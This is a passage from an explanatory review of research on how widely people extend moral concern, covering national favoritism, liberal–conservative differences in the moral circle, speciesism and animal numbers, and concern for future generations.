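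Other evidence counts against the pathogen theory. Earlier research had linked disease to collectivism (putting the group before the individual) across American states, but Hruschka and a colleague traced the pattern entirely to differences between Black and white Americans. In the 42-nation experiment, people in countries with a history of more infectious disease gave less to partners in general, but did not favor compatriots significantly more. If they feared infection from outsiders, they should have favored compatriots more. Disease may still affect behavior, since reminders of it make people conform more in experiments, but it does not seem to explain why countries differ in favoritism.

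The evidence that security reduces favoritism also has problems. Hruschka and Henrich used the death rates of early European settlers to check whether good government reduces favoritism or less favoritism improves government. Where settlers survived, they built institutions that often lasted, but colonizers set up governments to extract wealth in places where many settlers died. Settler deaths therefore affected later government for reasons unrelated to how much local people favored their relatives.

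But this method works only if settler deaths have no other connection with favoritism today. Many settlers died of malaria, which still kills people in some of the same places, so the pathogen theory could predict the same result. Statistical controls for disease solve this problem only if they measure disease well.

The security theory also predicts more universalism in rich countries, which Cappelen and colleagues did not find. Perhaps the studies measured different things. Researchers often measure favoritism by asking questions such as whether people would break a rule to help a friend. Good courts make such favors riskier and less necessary, even if people care just as much about their friends, but courts don't affect whom people would choose to give an imaginary gift. Institutions might therefore keep people from acting on their partiality without making them less partial, and they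 would do little to restrain a ruler who stood above them.

### Which evidence shows a cause?

Cappelen and colleagues tested whether democracy increases universalism by making two comparisons between people in the same country. Such comparisons come closer to showing cause and effect than correlations between national averages do.

The researchers found that people who had experienced more democracy were more universalist than their age and country would predict, by about 4 points for a lifetime of full democracy compared with a lifetime of full autocracy. Experience of democracy varies by age within a country. An 80-year-old Spaniard spent decades under Franco's dictatorship, while a 30-year-old has known only democracy. In a country that has recently lost its democracy, older people have experienced more of it than younger people. The result is statistically significant only with the researchers'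 correction for answers that seemed to be reversed.

The second comparison involved 2,741 migrants. Among those living in the same country, people born in more democratic countries were more universalist toward strangers in their new country, but hardly more generous to foreigners. This evidence is only suggestive, because migrants choose to leave and democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways. If the effect is real, democracy mostly leads people to treat their fellow citizens alike.

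Hruschka and Henrich describe stronger evidence from war. Michal Bauer and colleagues studied people in Georgia and Sierra Leone, where exposure to violence seems to have been largely a matter of chance. People who had experienced war between the ages of about 7 and 20 later shared more equally with members of their own group than other people did, but treated outsiders no differently. Insecurity can apparently increase favoritism by making people kinder to insiders, without making them harsher to outsiders.

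### Do countries differ a little or a lot?

Romano and colleagues concluded that nations hardly differ in favoritism, whereas Cappelen and colleagues found large differences. Most of this conflict comes from the tasks:

| | Game in 42 nations | Survey in 60 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep money or give it to a partner, who may also give | Divide money between two other people |
| Closer person | Compatriot | Relative, friend, neighbor, fellow believer, member of the same ethnic group or compatriot |
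| More distant person | Foreigner or person of unstated nationality | Compatriot or person from anywhere |
| Stakes | Mostly imaginary | Imaginary |
| Participants | Online panels | Mostly random telephone samples |
| Average advantage of compatriots over foreigners (in the game, over all others) | 3% of the budget | 25% of the budget |
| Standard deviation of that advantage between countries | 1.3% of the budget | 10.6% of the budget |

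In the game, people mainly decide how much money to keep, so a preference for compatriots can affect their choices only a little. In the survey, they keep nothing and decide only who gets the money, so both the average preference and the differences between countries are much larger. Relative to the average preference, countries differ about equally in the two studies, with a standard deviation of about 45% of the average advantage in the game and 42% in the survey.

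Country still accounts for more of the variance between individuals in the survey (8.4%) than in the game (about 1%). In the game, players' expectations of their partners and inconsistency in their choices added to the differences between individuals, which lowers the share due to country. The survey score also includes choices about relatives and neighbors, where local customs may matter more. Online panels probably recruit people who are more alike across countries than a random telephone sample would. The stakes are unlikely to explain the gap, because payment made no difference to favoritism in the game.

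However, the two studies rank countries differently. Brazil, Nigeria and Peru had weak favoritism in the game and high universalism in the survey, and China had the reverse, as one would expect if the two measures agreed. But Canada and Venezuela, which had the strongest favoritism of the 33 countries in both studies, scored slightly above the middle for universalism, and Pakistan had weak favoritism and low universalism. The rank correlation across the 33 countries is about −0.25, which is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. A fairer test would leave out the survey's questions about relatives and neighbors. Until someone runs that test, a country's place in either ranking is weak evidence of how much its people care about foreigners.

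## Does the breadth of moral concern depend on political ideology?

In the United States, people on the political left express moral concern for a wider range of beings than people on the right do, but both groups care most about their family and friends. The differences are largest when researchers ask about values, and they almost disappear in the prisoner's dilemma study of 42 nations.

Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, ran seven studies in which people placed themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative ("liberal" here has its American meaning, the political left). These are the main correlations with conservatism, so a positive number means that conservatives scored higher:

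| Study | Participants | Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 3,364 | Love for family | 0.07 |
| | | Love for friends | −0.07 |
| | | Love for all others | −0.20 |
| 1b | 13,156 | Importance of national security | 0.46 |
| | | Importance of values such as world peace and equality | −0.41 |
| 1c | 14,178 | Identification with community | 0.07 |
| | | Identification with country | 0.28 |
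| | | Identification with all humanity | −0.34 |
| 2a | 4,428 | Preference for loose over tight patterns of dots | −0.20 |
| 2b | 2,074 | The same, with other shapes | −0.15 |
| 3a | 131 | Share of 100 "moral units" given to humans | 0.32 |
| 3b | 263 | The same, with unlimited units | 0.14 |

Love for family differs very little by political ideology. If scores follow bell curves, the more conservative of two randomly chosen people loves family more about 52 times in 100, and rates national security as more important about 65 times in 100.

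The two strongest correlations come from the questions closest to politics. People who value equality may call themselves liberals for that reason, and people can want protection from enemies without caring less about foreigners.

Waytz and colleagues used moving dots to test whether the difference between liberals and conservatives extends beyond their views on policy. Participants saw pairs of boxes and clicked on the one they preferred. In some boxes the dots held together as a fixed triangle, and in others they drifted freely around each other. Conservatives liked the fixed shapes somewhat more, and people who liked them also tended to favor family and nation over wider circles. But the indirect statistical link from ideology through dot preference to social circles was barely distinguishable from zero, and the researchers had originally designed the task to test a different idea. Conservatives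 may have preferred the fixed shapes because they like order, regardless of whom they care about.

Participants in the first five studies were visitors to YourMorals.org, where liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than four to one. This imbalance probably had little effect on the direction of the results, since Waytz and colleagues found the same pattern in nationally representative American surveys from 1994 to 2014. The pattern also appeared in Canada, Australia and Western Europe, but less consistently in Eastern Europe.

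### What the heat maps show

Study 3a became famous because of a picture. The researchers recruited 131 US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of these, 64 were liberal, 31 moderate and 36 conservative.

In the first task, participants divided 100 moral units among the 16 categories twice, once to show how they actually divide their concern and once to show how it should ideally be divided. Conservatives gave more units to humans than liberals did both times (correlations of 0.32 and 0.26), so each group seems to approve of how it divides its concern. Because the sample was small, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.47.

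In the second task, participants saw the same categories drawn as 16 rings and clicked on the one that showed how far their moral circle extends. They were told that choosing a ring also included every ring inside it. Heat maps of the clicks show that liberals clicked more on the outer rings, which cover animals, plants and even rocks, and conservatives more on the inner ones.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security have used these maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own family and friends. The maps don't support this claim, because a click marks only the outer limit of a person's concern. Similarly, if a woman says Australia is the farthest place she has visited, that doesn't mean she spends more time there than at home. A liberal who clicked on "all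 living things" also included her parents and children, and the map can't show how much more she cares about them than about plants.

The original paper makes the mistake easy to make. Its caption says the maps indicate "highest moral allocation", but the text describes clicks on the extent of the circle. The two maps also use different color scales, so the same color does not stand for the same number on both.

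The first task better supports the popular reading, because the most liberal participants divided their units about equally between humans and nonhumans. But Waytz and colleagues report only totals for all humans and all nonhumans, so their results don't show whether anyone gave more to animals than to family.

Because a fixed budget forces trade-offs, the researchers let participants in study 3b hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans, but the correlation fell to 0.14, so ideology explained only about 2% of the variance. The total number of units was unrelated to ideology. The researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives have the same amount of concern but distribute it differently.

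That conclusion is shaky because participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the few people with the largest totals. Excluding the most extreme participant did not change the results, but the next largest totals would then dominate in the same way.

### Family first, left and right

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, tested the popular claim directly. One of the four researchers, Liane Young, had also worked on the 2019 paper. They used three sets of American data:

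- a nationally representative sample of 1,000 people, who completed a short form of the Moral Expansiveness Scale
- four earlier online samples with 3,201 people in total, who completed a longer version
- a new sample of 899 people with similar numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, who completed the scale and also divided 100 points among categories such as close others, human outgroups, future generations, animals and criminals.

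Liberals, moderates and conservatives all gave close others the most concern, on both the open ratings and the fixed budget. On the open ratings, liberals gave more concern to distant targets without giving less to close ones. On the fixed budget of 100 points, liberals gave more than conservatives did to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends.

The open ratings can't fully settle whether wide concern takes anything away from close relationships, because nearly everyone gives family the top rating, which can hide large differences in how much they care. *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, a preprint that covers the first two sets of data, reports that people with more concern for distant others also had more for close ones, but some of this may come from people who rate everything high. With the fixed budget, which avoids both problems, liberals did give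 up a little of their concern for family. Liberals therefore don't put strangers first, but there is some support for the claim that they put somewhat less weight on family relative to everyone else.

The differences between left and right are also small. Kyle Fiore Law told Dolan that ideology often accounts for only 1% to 3% of the variance in concern for distant targets. If so, the more liberal of two randomly chosen people would show more concern only about 53% to 56% of the time.

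In the four online samples, conservatives gave slightly more moral concern than liberals to artificial intelligence, such as supercomputers, so liberals do not have wider concern in every direction. In the representative sample, very conservative people were the only group without a clear gap between their concern for relatives and for outgroups, because they rated relatives lower than other groups did. This pattern did not appear in the new sample, so it may have been a fluke.

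All of these answers were free. Nobody had to give up money or time, and Law wants to repeat the work with real costs.

### Ideology in 42 nations

Behavior in games suggests that the gap between left and right is smaller still. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Political ideology, cooperation and national parochialism across 42 nations*, returned to the 42-nation prisoner's dilemma, in which most of the money was imaginary. Participants had also placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong conservative) to 10 (strong liberal). A positive correlation here means that liberals scored higher:

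| Measure | Correlation with liberalism | Nations where it was significant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount given to partners in general | 0.03 | 4 |
| Amount expected from partners | 0.02 | 5 |
| Favoritism toward compatriots | −0.02 | 6 |
| Identification with own nation | −0.07 | 19 |
| Identification with the world as a whole | 0.11 | 21 |

The results may be more consistent across nations than they look in the last column. Most nations had about 400 participants, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.10 to be statistically significant. A weak link could exist in every nation and go undetected in most of them.

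The average correlations are a better guide, and for behavior they are close to zero. Inconsistent choices in the game would weaken any correlation, but even if nine tenths of the variation in favoritism were noise, the true correlation would be only about −0.06 (−0.02 divided by the square root of 0.1).

Ideology was more closely related to how people described themselves than to how they played the game. Liberals identified more with the world in every nation except Taiwan. This fits the American studies, where the largest differences also came from questions about values and identity.

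The links between ideology and behavior were stronger in richer countries with more effective governments. Romano and colleagues suggest that people can act on their personal values more freely once their basic needs are met. The links came mainly from people with extremely liberal views, not extreme conservatives.

A person who treats foreigners and compatriots alike may still favor another kind of group, such as their own political party. Daniel Balliet and colleagues found that during a US election, Democrats and Republicans both cooperated more with members of their own party. We therefore cannot assume that a liberal ruler would treat everyone alike, especially his political opponents.

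### Why left-wing views go together

People who want more spending on the poor often also want more immigration and a smaller army. A general preference for government spending can't explain this combination, since armies are expensive. In a 2023 paper, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann offered moral universalism, or giving strangers nearly as much weight as friends, as part of the explanation. As Cappelen and colleagues summarize the argument, state welfare helps strangers whom family or village charity would miss, and immigration, foreign aid and climate policy help people even farther away, while a strong military defends the boundary between "us" and "them". Universalists should therefore favor all of these left-wing positions.

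Cappelen and colleagues tested this in their 60-country survey by asking people about such policies. The table shows how much support, on a four-point scale, changes as each kind of universalism rises from 0 (everything to the closer person) to 50 (an equal split), with the other kind held constant:

| Left-wing view | Domestic universalism | Foreign universalism |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce inequality at home | 0.09 | 0.00 |
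| Give more priority to the poor abroad | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Give more priority to the global environment | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Accept immigrants in the country | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Accept immigrants in one's own area | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Put less emphasis on a strong military | −0.03 | 0.11 |

As one would expect, people who are more generous to strangers at home tend to be more supportive of helping people at home, and the same holds for generosity to foreigners and support for helping people abroad. The effects are small, though they are often as large as those of a college degree and larger than those of income. Even among the most universalist respondents, most agreed that their government should focus on its own poor.

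The connection also depends heavily on where people live. In rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and Israel, it was about half as strong as in rich Western ones. In poor and middle-income countries, universalism predicted hardly any left-wing views. The 2023 study, which covered only seven countries, also found weaker links in Brazil and South Korea than in the West.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people outside the West may form their political views on grounds other than universalism, or that Western politicians talk more about nationalism and openness. Worse data from poorer countries probably doesn't explain the difference, since universalism predicted helping a stranger equally well in rich and poor countries. A left-wing leader in Nigeria or Indonesia therefore doesn't necessarily care about a wider range of people than a right-wing one.

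### What conservatives can reply

Conservatives can object that the questionnaires measure breadth in ways that favor liberals. The 30 targets in the original Moral Expansiveness Scale include six plants and landscapes but no unborn child, which many conservatives care deeply about. Waytz and colleagues count love of friends as broader than love of family, though they acknowledge that some liberals may feel closer to their friends than to their family. The objection is fair for total scores, but it has less force against results about specific targets, such as foreigners.

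Another reply is that concern for distant people is easy to express when others bear the burden. In the 60-country survey, people with higher overall universalism were more welcoming to immigrants in their country, but not clearly so to immigrants in their own area. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that universalists may support immigration as long as it doesn't harm them. But people who were more generous to strangers at home were also more willing to accept immigrants in their own area, perhaps because they were thinking of newcomers from elsewhere in the same country.

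The most important reply is that duties to particular people may do more good than a weaker concern for everyone. Theresa May, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, said in 2016 that a citizen of the world is "a citizen of nowhere". One could defend her view by arguing that people with definite duties to particular others know who depends on them and can't leave the work to someone else.

Suppose ten parents each have one child and ten hours a week to spend on children. If each parent looks after their own child, every child gets ten hours from someone who knows them well. If each parent instead spends an hour with every child, every child still gets ten hours, but nine of those hours come from people who know them less well. The parents therefore do more good in total, even by an impartial standard, when they put their own children first.

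If one parent dies and the other nine still look after only their own children, the orphan gets nothing, whereas if the nine divide their time equally, all ten children get nine hours each. The conservative argument works best when everyone has somebody to look after them and the caregivers have similar means. It would be a poor defense for a ruler who controlled nearly all of a society's wealth and provided only for his own circle, because nobody else could provide for the people outside it.

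## How much do people care about animals?

Most people care about animals to some degree, but few give animals' interests much weight against human ones. A driver who has just bought a chicken for dinner may still brake for a hedgehog. Braking takes almost no effort, so it shows only that he gives the hedgehog's interests some weight. Buying the chicken suggests that he gives animals' interests little weight, or that he has never thought about how much they matter.

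### A scale for speciesism

In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) developed a scale to measure speciesism, a term from philosophy. They wrote 27 statements about animals, consulted experts including Peter Singer, and had 1,108 Americans rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The final scale has six of these statements. One is that animals always count for less than humans. Others are that it is acceptable to keep animals in circuses, to trade them like possessions, and to do medical experiments on them that nobody would do on a human.

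The average score was 3.64, slightly more favorable to animals than the midpoint. Scores are also stable. When 333 people retook the test four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.88.

In a further sample of 242 Americans, Caviola and colleagues compared speciesism with other attitudes. One was social dominance orientation, a liking for hierarchy between groups of people:

| Attitude or trait | Correlation with speciesism | After allowing for social dominance orientation |
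|---|---|---|
| Social dominance orientation | 0.42 | |
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Conservatism | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | −0.31 |

The link between speciesism and racism disappears once social dominance orientation is held constant, so they seem to go together because some people like hierarchies of every kind. Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is psychologically a form of prejudice. This finding concerns the kind of person who holds speciesist views and doesn't settle whether those views are mistaken.

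The scale also can't isolate speciesism in the strict sense, because someone who only thinks that animals feel less than humans do would agree with the first statement too.

People with high speciesism scores were more likely to choose a meat snack as a reward, according to *A New, Validated Measure Of Speciesism*, a summary by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates. But opposition to speciesism and the belief that eating animals is wrong were separate attitudes that correlated only moderately (0.35), so someone who objects to animal circuses may still eat pork.

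### Two sinking boats

Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, made people choose. They told 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one. One boat held people and the other held dogs or pigs, in numbers from 1 to 100. Participants could also answer that they couldn't decide. These were the choices with one passenger on each boat:

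| | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, human or dog | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Adults, human or dog | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Children, human or pig | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Adults, human or pig | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When choosing between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of the children chose to save the dogs and 61% of the adults chose to save the human. Most children also chose to save ten pigs over one human. Wilks et al. write in their summary that almost all adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, which overstates their result for dogs.

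When adults chose between saving one stranger and saving dogs from drowning, the share who saved the human fell from 85% against one dog to 61% against 100. Roughly a quarter of adults therefore apparently value a dog somewhere between a hundredth as much as a human and equally. Those who let 100 dogs drown give a dog less than a hundredth of a human's weight, but they may still give it some, since they couldn't save both the dogs and the human.

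The pattern held even without the children who saved ten plates over a person, so the children were not just picking the bigger number. In a second study, Wilks et al. asked 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The gap between children and adults was about as large, so the children were not simply reporting which animals they liked.

Paruzel-Czachura et al. (2024) found a similar gap in Poland, both in a task with Lego figures and a runaway train and in one where participants chose who should get a snack. Children and adults favored humans over chimpanzees more strongly than over dogs, although chimpanzees are much more closely related to us. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than resemblance to humans.

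### Species or intelligence?

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people save humans first because they are human or because they are more intelligent. Most of the adults in the study put a human ahead of a chimpanzee even when the two had the same mental abilities.

Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, extended the test to children. They told 307 people in the United States and Spain a story about magical snow that had made some humans and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally. Participants then chose whom to save from a sinking boat. In this table, 1 means that everyone saved the person, −1 means that everyone saved the monkey, and 0 means no preference overall:

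| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or less clever monkey | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Less clever person or equally less clever monkey | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any human | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.09 | −0.45 |

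When the story gave the monkey a clever person's intelligence, the American adults' preference for the person fell by only about a fifth, so most of the preference has some other source. Species membership may not explain all of the rest. People also live longer than monkeys and usually have someone who will mourn them for years, and the story did not rule out either consideration.

Adults in both countries also tended to save a more intelligent person over a less intelligent one, which is some evidence against the common claim that everybody regards all humans as equals.

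The Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys. The adults had no clear preference, even when the person was clever and the monkeys were not, and they no longer differed significantly from the children. Their answers were very different from those of the Americans who chose to let 100 dogs drown. The exact weight people give animals in such dilemmas probably depends heavily on the story and the sample, and nobody has checked it against choices with real consequences.

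### Is the priority innate or learned?

Wilks et al. found that five-year-olds mostly don't rank humans far above animals, and that nine-year-olds do so hardly more. This is evidence against the idea that the ranking is an instinct that works from early childhood. Wilks et al. suggest that adolescents learn it from a society that uses animals for food and experiments. Children in cities seldom see animals used in these ways.

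However, a trait that appears late need not be learned. Beards, for example, grow without teaching. The adults also belonged to earlier generations, and older adults favored humans over dogs somewhat more than younger ones did, so today's children might keep their current views as they age. Researchers would have to follow the same people into adulthood to find out.

Adults may also understand better what a human death does to a family. Wilks et al. found that children and adults gave humans, dogs and pigs similar ratings for intelligence and for the capacity to suffer, so different beliefs about minds can't explain much of the gap.

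Comparing children with different experiences provides evidence that concern for animals is learned. American children who regularly spent time with dogs slightly favored dogs over humans on average, while other children slightly favored humans, although families that love animals may also be more likely to own dogs. Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza found that only older children and adults judged animals by their usefulness as food. Only adults considered animals' capacity to suffer, so people seem to gain a reason to care about animals as they grow up, as well as reasons not to.

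Still, some of the priority people give humans may not be learned. Even the youngest group in these studies chose humans over pigs more often than the reverse, and favoritism toward human ingroups appears by preschool age. Most likely, children start with a weak preference for humans, and their culture strengthens it and teaches them which animals are exceptions.

### Dogs, cows and spiders

The exceptions vary a lot between places. Some people in China eat dogs, many Hindus revere cows, and horsemeat has become less popular in much of the West. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, call the tendency to value pets over other animals "pet speciesism". For example, a person can adore dogs and think little of pigs, which are about as intelligent. Pet speciesism correlates only moderately with putting humans above animals.

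Concern for nature is a poor guide to concern for animals. Conservationists usually try to save species and habitats, and may kill individual animals to do it, as when they poison rats on an island to protect its seabirds. In surveys of hundreds of thousands of people, *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) found that at least 25% valued nature over humans and about 35% valued humans over nature, but "nature" includes forests and rivers as well as animals.

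Among animals, people care least about insects and other small creatures, as on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, and about any that frighten them. Neldner and Wilks report in *How Do Children Value Animals?* that children love pets and beautiful animals but fear snakes and spiders.

The sinking-boat studies all took place in Western countries, so they don't show whether people elsewhere favor humans over animals as strongly. The broadest evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a 2018 online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Participants from 233 countries and territories favored humans over pets, and this was one of the two strongest preferences worldwide. The preference was noticeably weaker in a group of countries that included much of Latin America. However, the participants were all volunteers with internet access.

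*Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with a more varied sample of 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities, in countries such as Zambia, Syria, Indonesia and Peru. People generally agreed that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every society they denied that animals think like humans. Communities disagreed more about whether animals feel as humans do. The belief that human thinking is special appeared early and stayed stable with age, so it alone can't explain why adults favor humans so much more than children do.

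Religions differ on how people should treat animals. In Genesis, God gives people "every moving thing that lives" for food. Jains regard non-harm (*ahimsa*) as a central duty, and some Jain monks sweep the ground ahead of them to avoid crushing insects. Hindus and Buddhists also honor the principle, though many eat meat. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 39% of Indian adults called themselves vegetarian, including 92% of Jains and 44% of Hindus. People may follow a religious diet to stay pure or gain a better rebirth, as well as out of concern for animals, so the figures don't measure moral concern directly. They do show that almost an entire community can avoid meat, even if some members aren't especially fond of animals.

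### The meat paradox

Most people eat animals but don't want to hurt them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to reconcile the two is to believe that the animals one eats have little mental capacity. According to Caviola and colleagues, people think that pigs, cows and chickens are less capable of suffering than cats, dogs and horses, and they attribute less of a mind to animals when they have just eaten meat or expect to eat it soon.

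Two experiments suggest that treating an animal as food influences what people believe about it. In 2010, Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave people either dried beef or cashew nuts to eat, then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef thought a cow deserved less moral concern than those who ate nuts did. In 2011, Boyka Bratanova and colleagues described a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea to participants. Those who were told that locals eat it thought it was less able to suffer, even though the rest of the description was the same.

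When meat eaters play down the suffering of cows, it is evidence that they care, since a person with no concern for cows would have no reason to do so. But playing down the suffering also makes the concern easier to ignore. Meat eaters also defend eating meat as natural, normal, necessary and nice.

Laws and purchases show the same divide. In a European Union survey published in 2023, 84% of respondents wanted better protection for farm animals in their country. In 2018, Californians voted by about 63% to 37% to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals. But world meat production has grown about fivefold since 1961, while the human population has less than tripled. Much of this growth came from people in Asia and Latin America who could not afford much meat before, and who were not part of the European survey or the California vote.

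A person can consistently vote for better conditions for hens and then buy the cheapest eggs. Buying better eggs costs one shopper more every week and changes very little, whereas a law changes conditions for millions of hens and makes everyone share the cost. A small positive *w* could explain both choices. If so, support should fall as the cost rises. In 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming after opponents warned of higher prices.

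### How many animals?

Critics who say that human morality leaves out most beings are relying on numbers like these:

| Animals killed by people | Estimate per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals slaughtered for meat | More than 80 billion | 2022 |
| Chickens among them | About 75 billion | 2022 |
| Farmed fish | 78 to 171 billion | 2019 |
| Fish caught in the wild | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | Average for 2000 to 2019 |
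| Farmed insects | About 1 trillion | Around 2020 |

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations collects the figures for land animals from governments. They amount to about ten animals per person and include about 1.5 billion pigs and 300 million cattle, but not the billions of male chicks that hatcheries kill because they will never lay eggs.

Governments record fish by weight, not number, so the researchers Alison Mood and Phil Brooke and their colleagues made the fish estimates by dividing each species' catch by the typical weight of one fish. A tonne of salmon at 5 kilograms each is 200 fish, but a tonne of anchovies at 20 grams each is 50,000. The ranges are so wide because the totals depend heavily on small species whose average weight nobody knows exactly. The insect figure, from the research group Rethink Priorities, is even rougher because farms rarely publish their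 numbers and the industry is changing quickly.

Wild animals are far more numerous. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive, or 2.5 million per person.

Humans are a minority of the beings that can suffer, even if only mammals and birds can, because farms alone hold more than three chickens per person at any moment. If ants can suffer too, humans are a negligible fraction. It is less certain that most of these beings lie outside most people's moral circles. People clearly give chickens very little weight, but laws against cruelty and votes for larger cages suggest that many people give them some.

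### Do animals matter less?

Many philosophers think that animals deserve some concern but less than humans. Shelly Kagan defends this view in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), arguing that moral status comes in degrees and rises with a being's mental capacities. A person can plan a career, keep a promise and care about how her life goes as a whole, and a mouse can do none of these. On Kagan's view, this gives her interests more weight than the mouse's, even when both feel the same amount of pain. His view would also explain why almost nobody thinks saving two mice is better than saving one child.

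Singer replies that pain is equally bad no matter who feels it. A professor's toothache does not matter more than that of a man who never finished school, and it is hard to see why intelligence should count between species if it doesn't count within ours. Equal concern for equal interests does not make every life equally valuable, so Singer can still agree that the child should be saved first, since she would lose a longer and richer future.

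The hardest cases for Kagan's side are humans with severe mental disabilities, some of whom have less mental capacity than a chimpanzee. Few people would accept that these humans matter less than the chimpanzee. Carl Cohen, a philosopher who defended animal experiments, answered in 1986 that rights belong to human beings as a kind, whatever a particular person can do. But it is unclear why a person's status should depend on abilities that other members of the species have. Bernard Williams instead defended loyalty to one's own species, much as others defend loyalty to family or country, but this would at most justify favoring humans, not excluding animals from moral concern.

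Animal farming would not be a minor issue even if animals had low moral status. If a chicken's suffering counted for a thousandth as much as the same suffering in a human, the suffering of the 75 billion chickens slaughtered each year would matter as much as the same suffering in 75 million people. To dismiss it, someone would have to believe that chickens hardly suffer or give their suffering almost no weight.

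## How much do people care about future people and artificial minds?

Most people say they care about future generations, but less than they care about foreigners or animals alive today. Opinion on artificial minds is more divided. In a 2024 American survey, 43% of the public agreed that if AI systems have feelings, society should protect their welfare for their own sake, and 32% disagreed.

### Generations to come

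*Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* calls people who will live centuries from now "the ultimate outgroup" because they are complete strangers and can't repay or punish anyone alive today. Like the recipient in a dictator game, they can only take what others leave them, so nobody helps them in the hope of getting something back.

When asked directly, people express a lot of concern for future generations. *Responsibility to future generations* drew on four surveys from 34 countries and found that people care about later generations even if this means giving up benefits for those alive now. Political ideology, age and gender made almost no difference. According to Law and Syropoulos (2026), most Americans of every political affiliation say they care about people living centuries from now, but they rarely talk about it, so they may underestimate how much others care.

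How much concern a survey finds depends on its method. In surveys of 41,899 Europeans, the share who cited future generations as a reason to protect the environment ranged from 25% to 79%. Interviewers in one survey noted whether people mentioned future generations, while people in another chose from a checklist of reasons.

In the 15 studies in *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, people gave future generations much less moral concern than they gave present-day human outgroups, animals and plants. This was true for both open ratings and fixed budgets, and even among people who usually care a great deal about future generations.

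Part of the reason may be that "future generations" brings nobody in particular to mind. According to *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, people picture distant events only vaguely, which weakens their feelings about them. Psyche's *The empathy gap that is imperilling future generations* notes that people also find it easier to empathize with one person than with a group. They might do more for a particular child in the year 2300, but nobody can identify such a child yet.

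### How fast does concern fall?

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Future-Thinking*, ran five studies with 1,652 people and found that concern declines as the future gets more distant. Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1994) asked Americans to choose between programs that would save lives now and programs that would save more lives later. The median respondent valued one life today as much as about 2.3 lives in five years, or 45 lives in a hundred years. That gives a life a century away a weight *w* of 1/45, or about 2%.

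If the weight after *t* years is written as e^(−*rt*), the answers imply a rate *r* of about 17% a year over the first five years but only 3.8% a year over the whole century. Most of the drop therefore comes early, and people may not distinguish much between someone living in 300 years and someone living in 400.

The figure of 45 probably understates how much people care about future lives. Many of Cropper's respondents expected better technology to save those lives anyway. When Shane Frederick asked people in 2003 to compare a death from pollution next year with one a century later, most considered them equally bad. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) also point out that the future is uncertain. Someone who thinks a program has less than a one in ten chance of saving ten future lives should prefer to save one life today, even if she gives all lives equal weight.

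### What do people give up?

In 2014, Oliver Hauser and colleagues tested whether people would give up real money for those who come after them. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. Otherwise the next group got nothing.

Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) cite this experiment as evidence that people put present generations first. The pools almost always ran out, but a minority of players caused most of the damage. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the next group gets nothing. When the players voted and everyone received the median amount, the pools usually survived.

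Most players were therefore willing to give up something for their successors, though the successors were people much like themselves who would play soon afterwards. Voting protected the next group because the majority could overrule the greediest players. If one person decided alone, the next group would be protected only if that person belonged to the majority.

### Making people happy or making happy people

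Someone can care about everyone who will live in the year 3000 without wanting there to be more of them. Engineers who bury nuclear waste deep underground are protecting whoever lives nearby later, but whether extra happy people would make the world better is a different question. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought they would not: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

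The intuition of neutrality is the view that creating a happy person is morally neutral. Many philosophers also hold that creating a miserable person is bad, and the two claims together are called the asymmetry. Philosophers have generally assumed that most people find neutrality intuitive.

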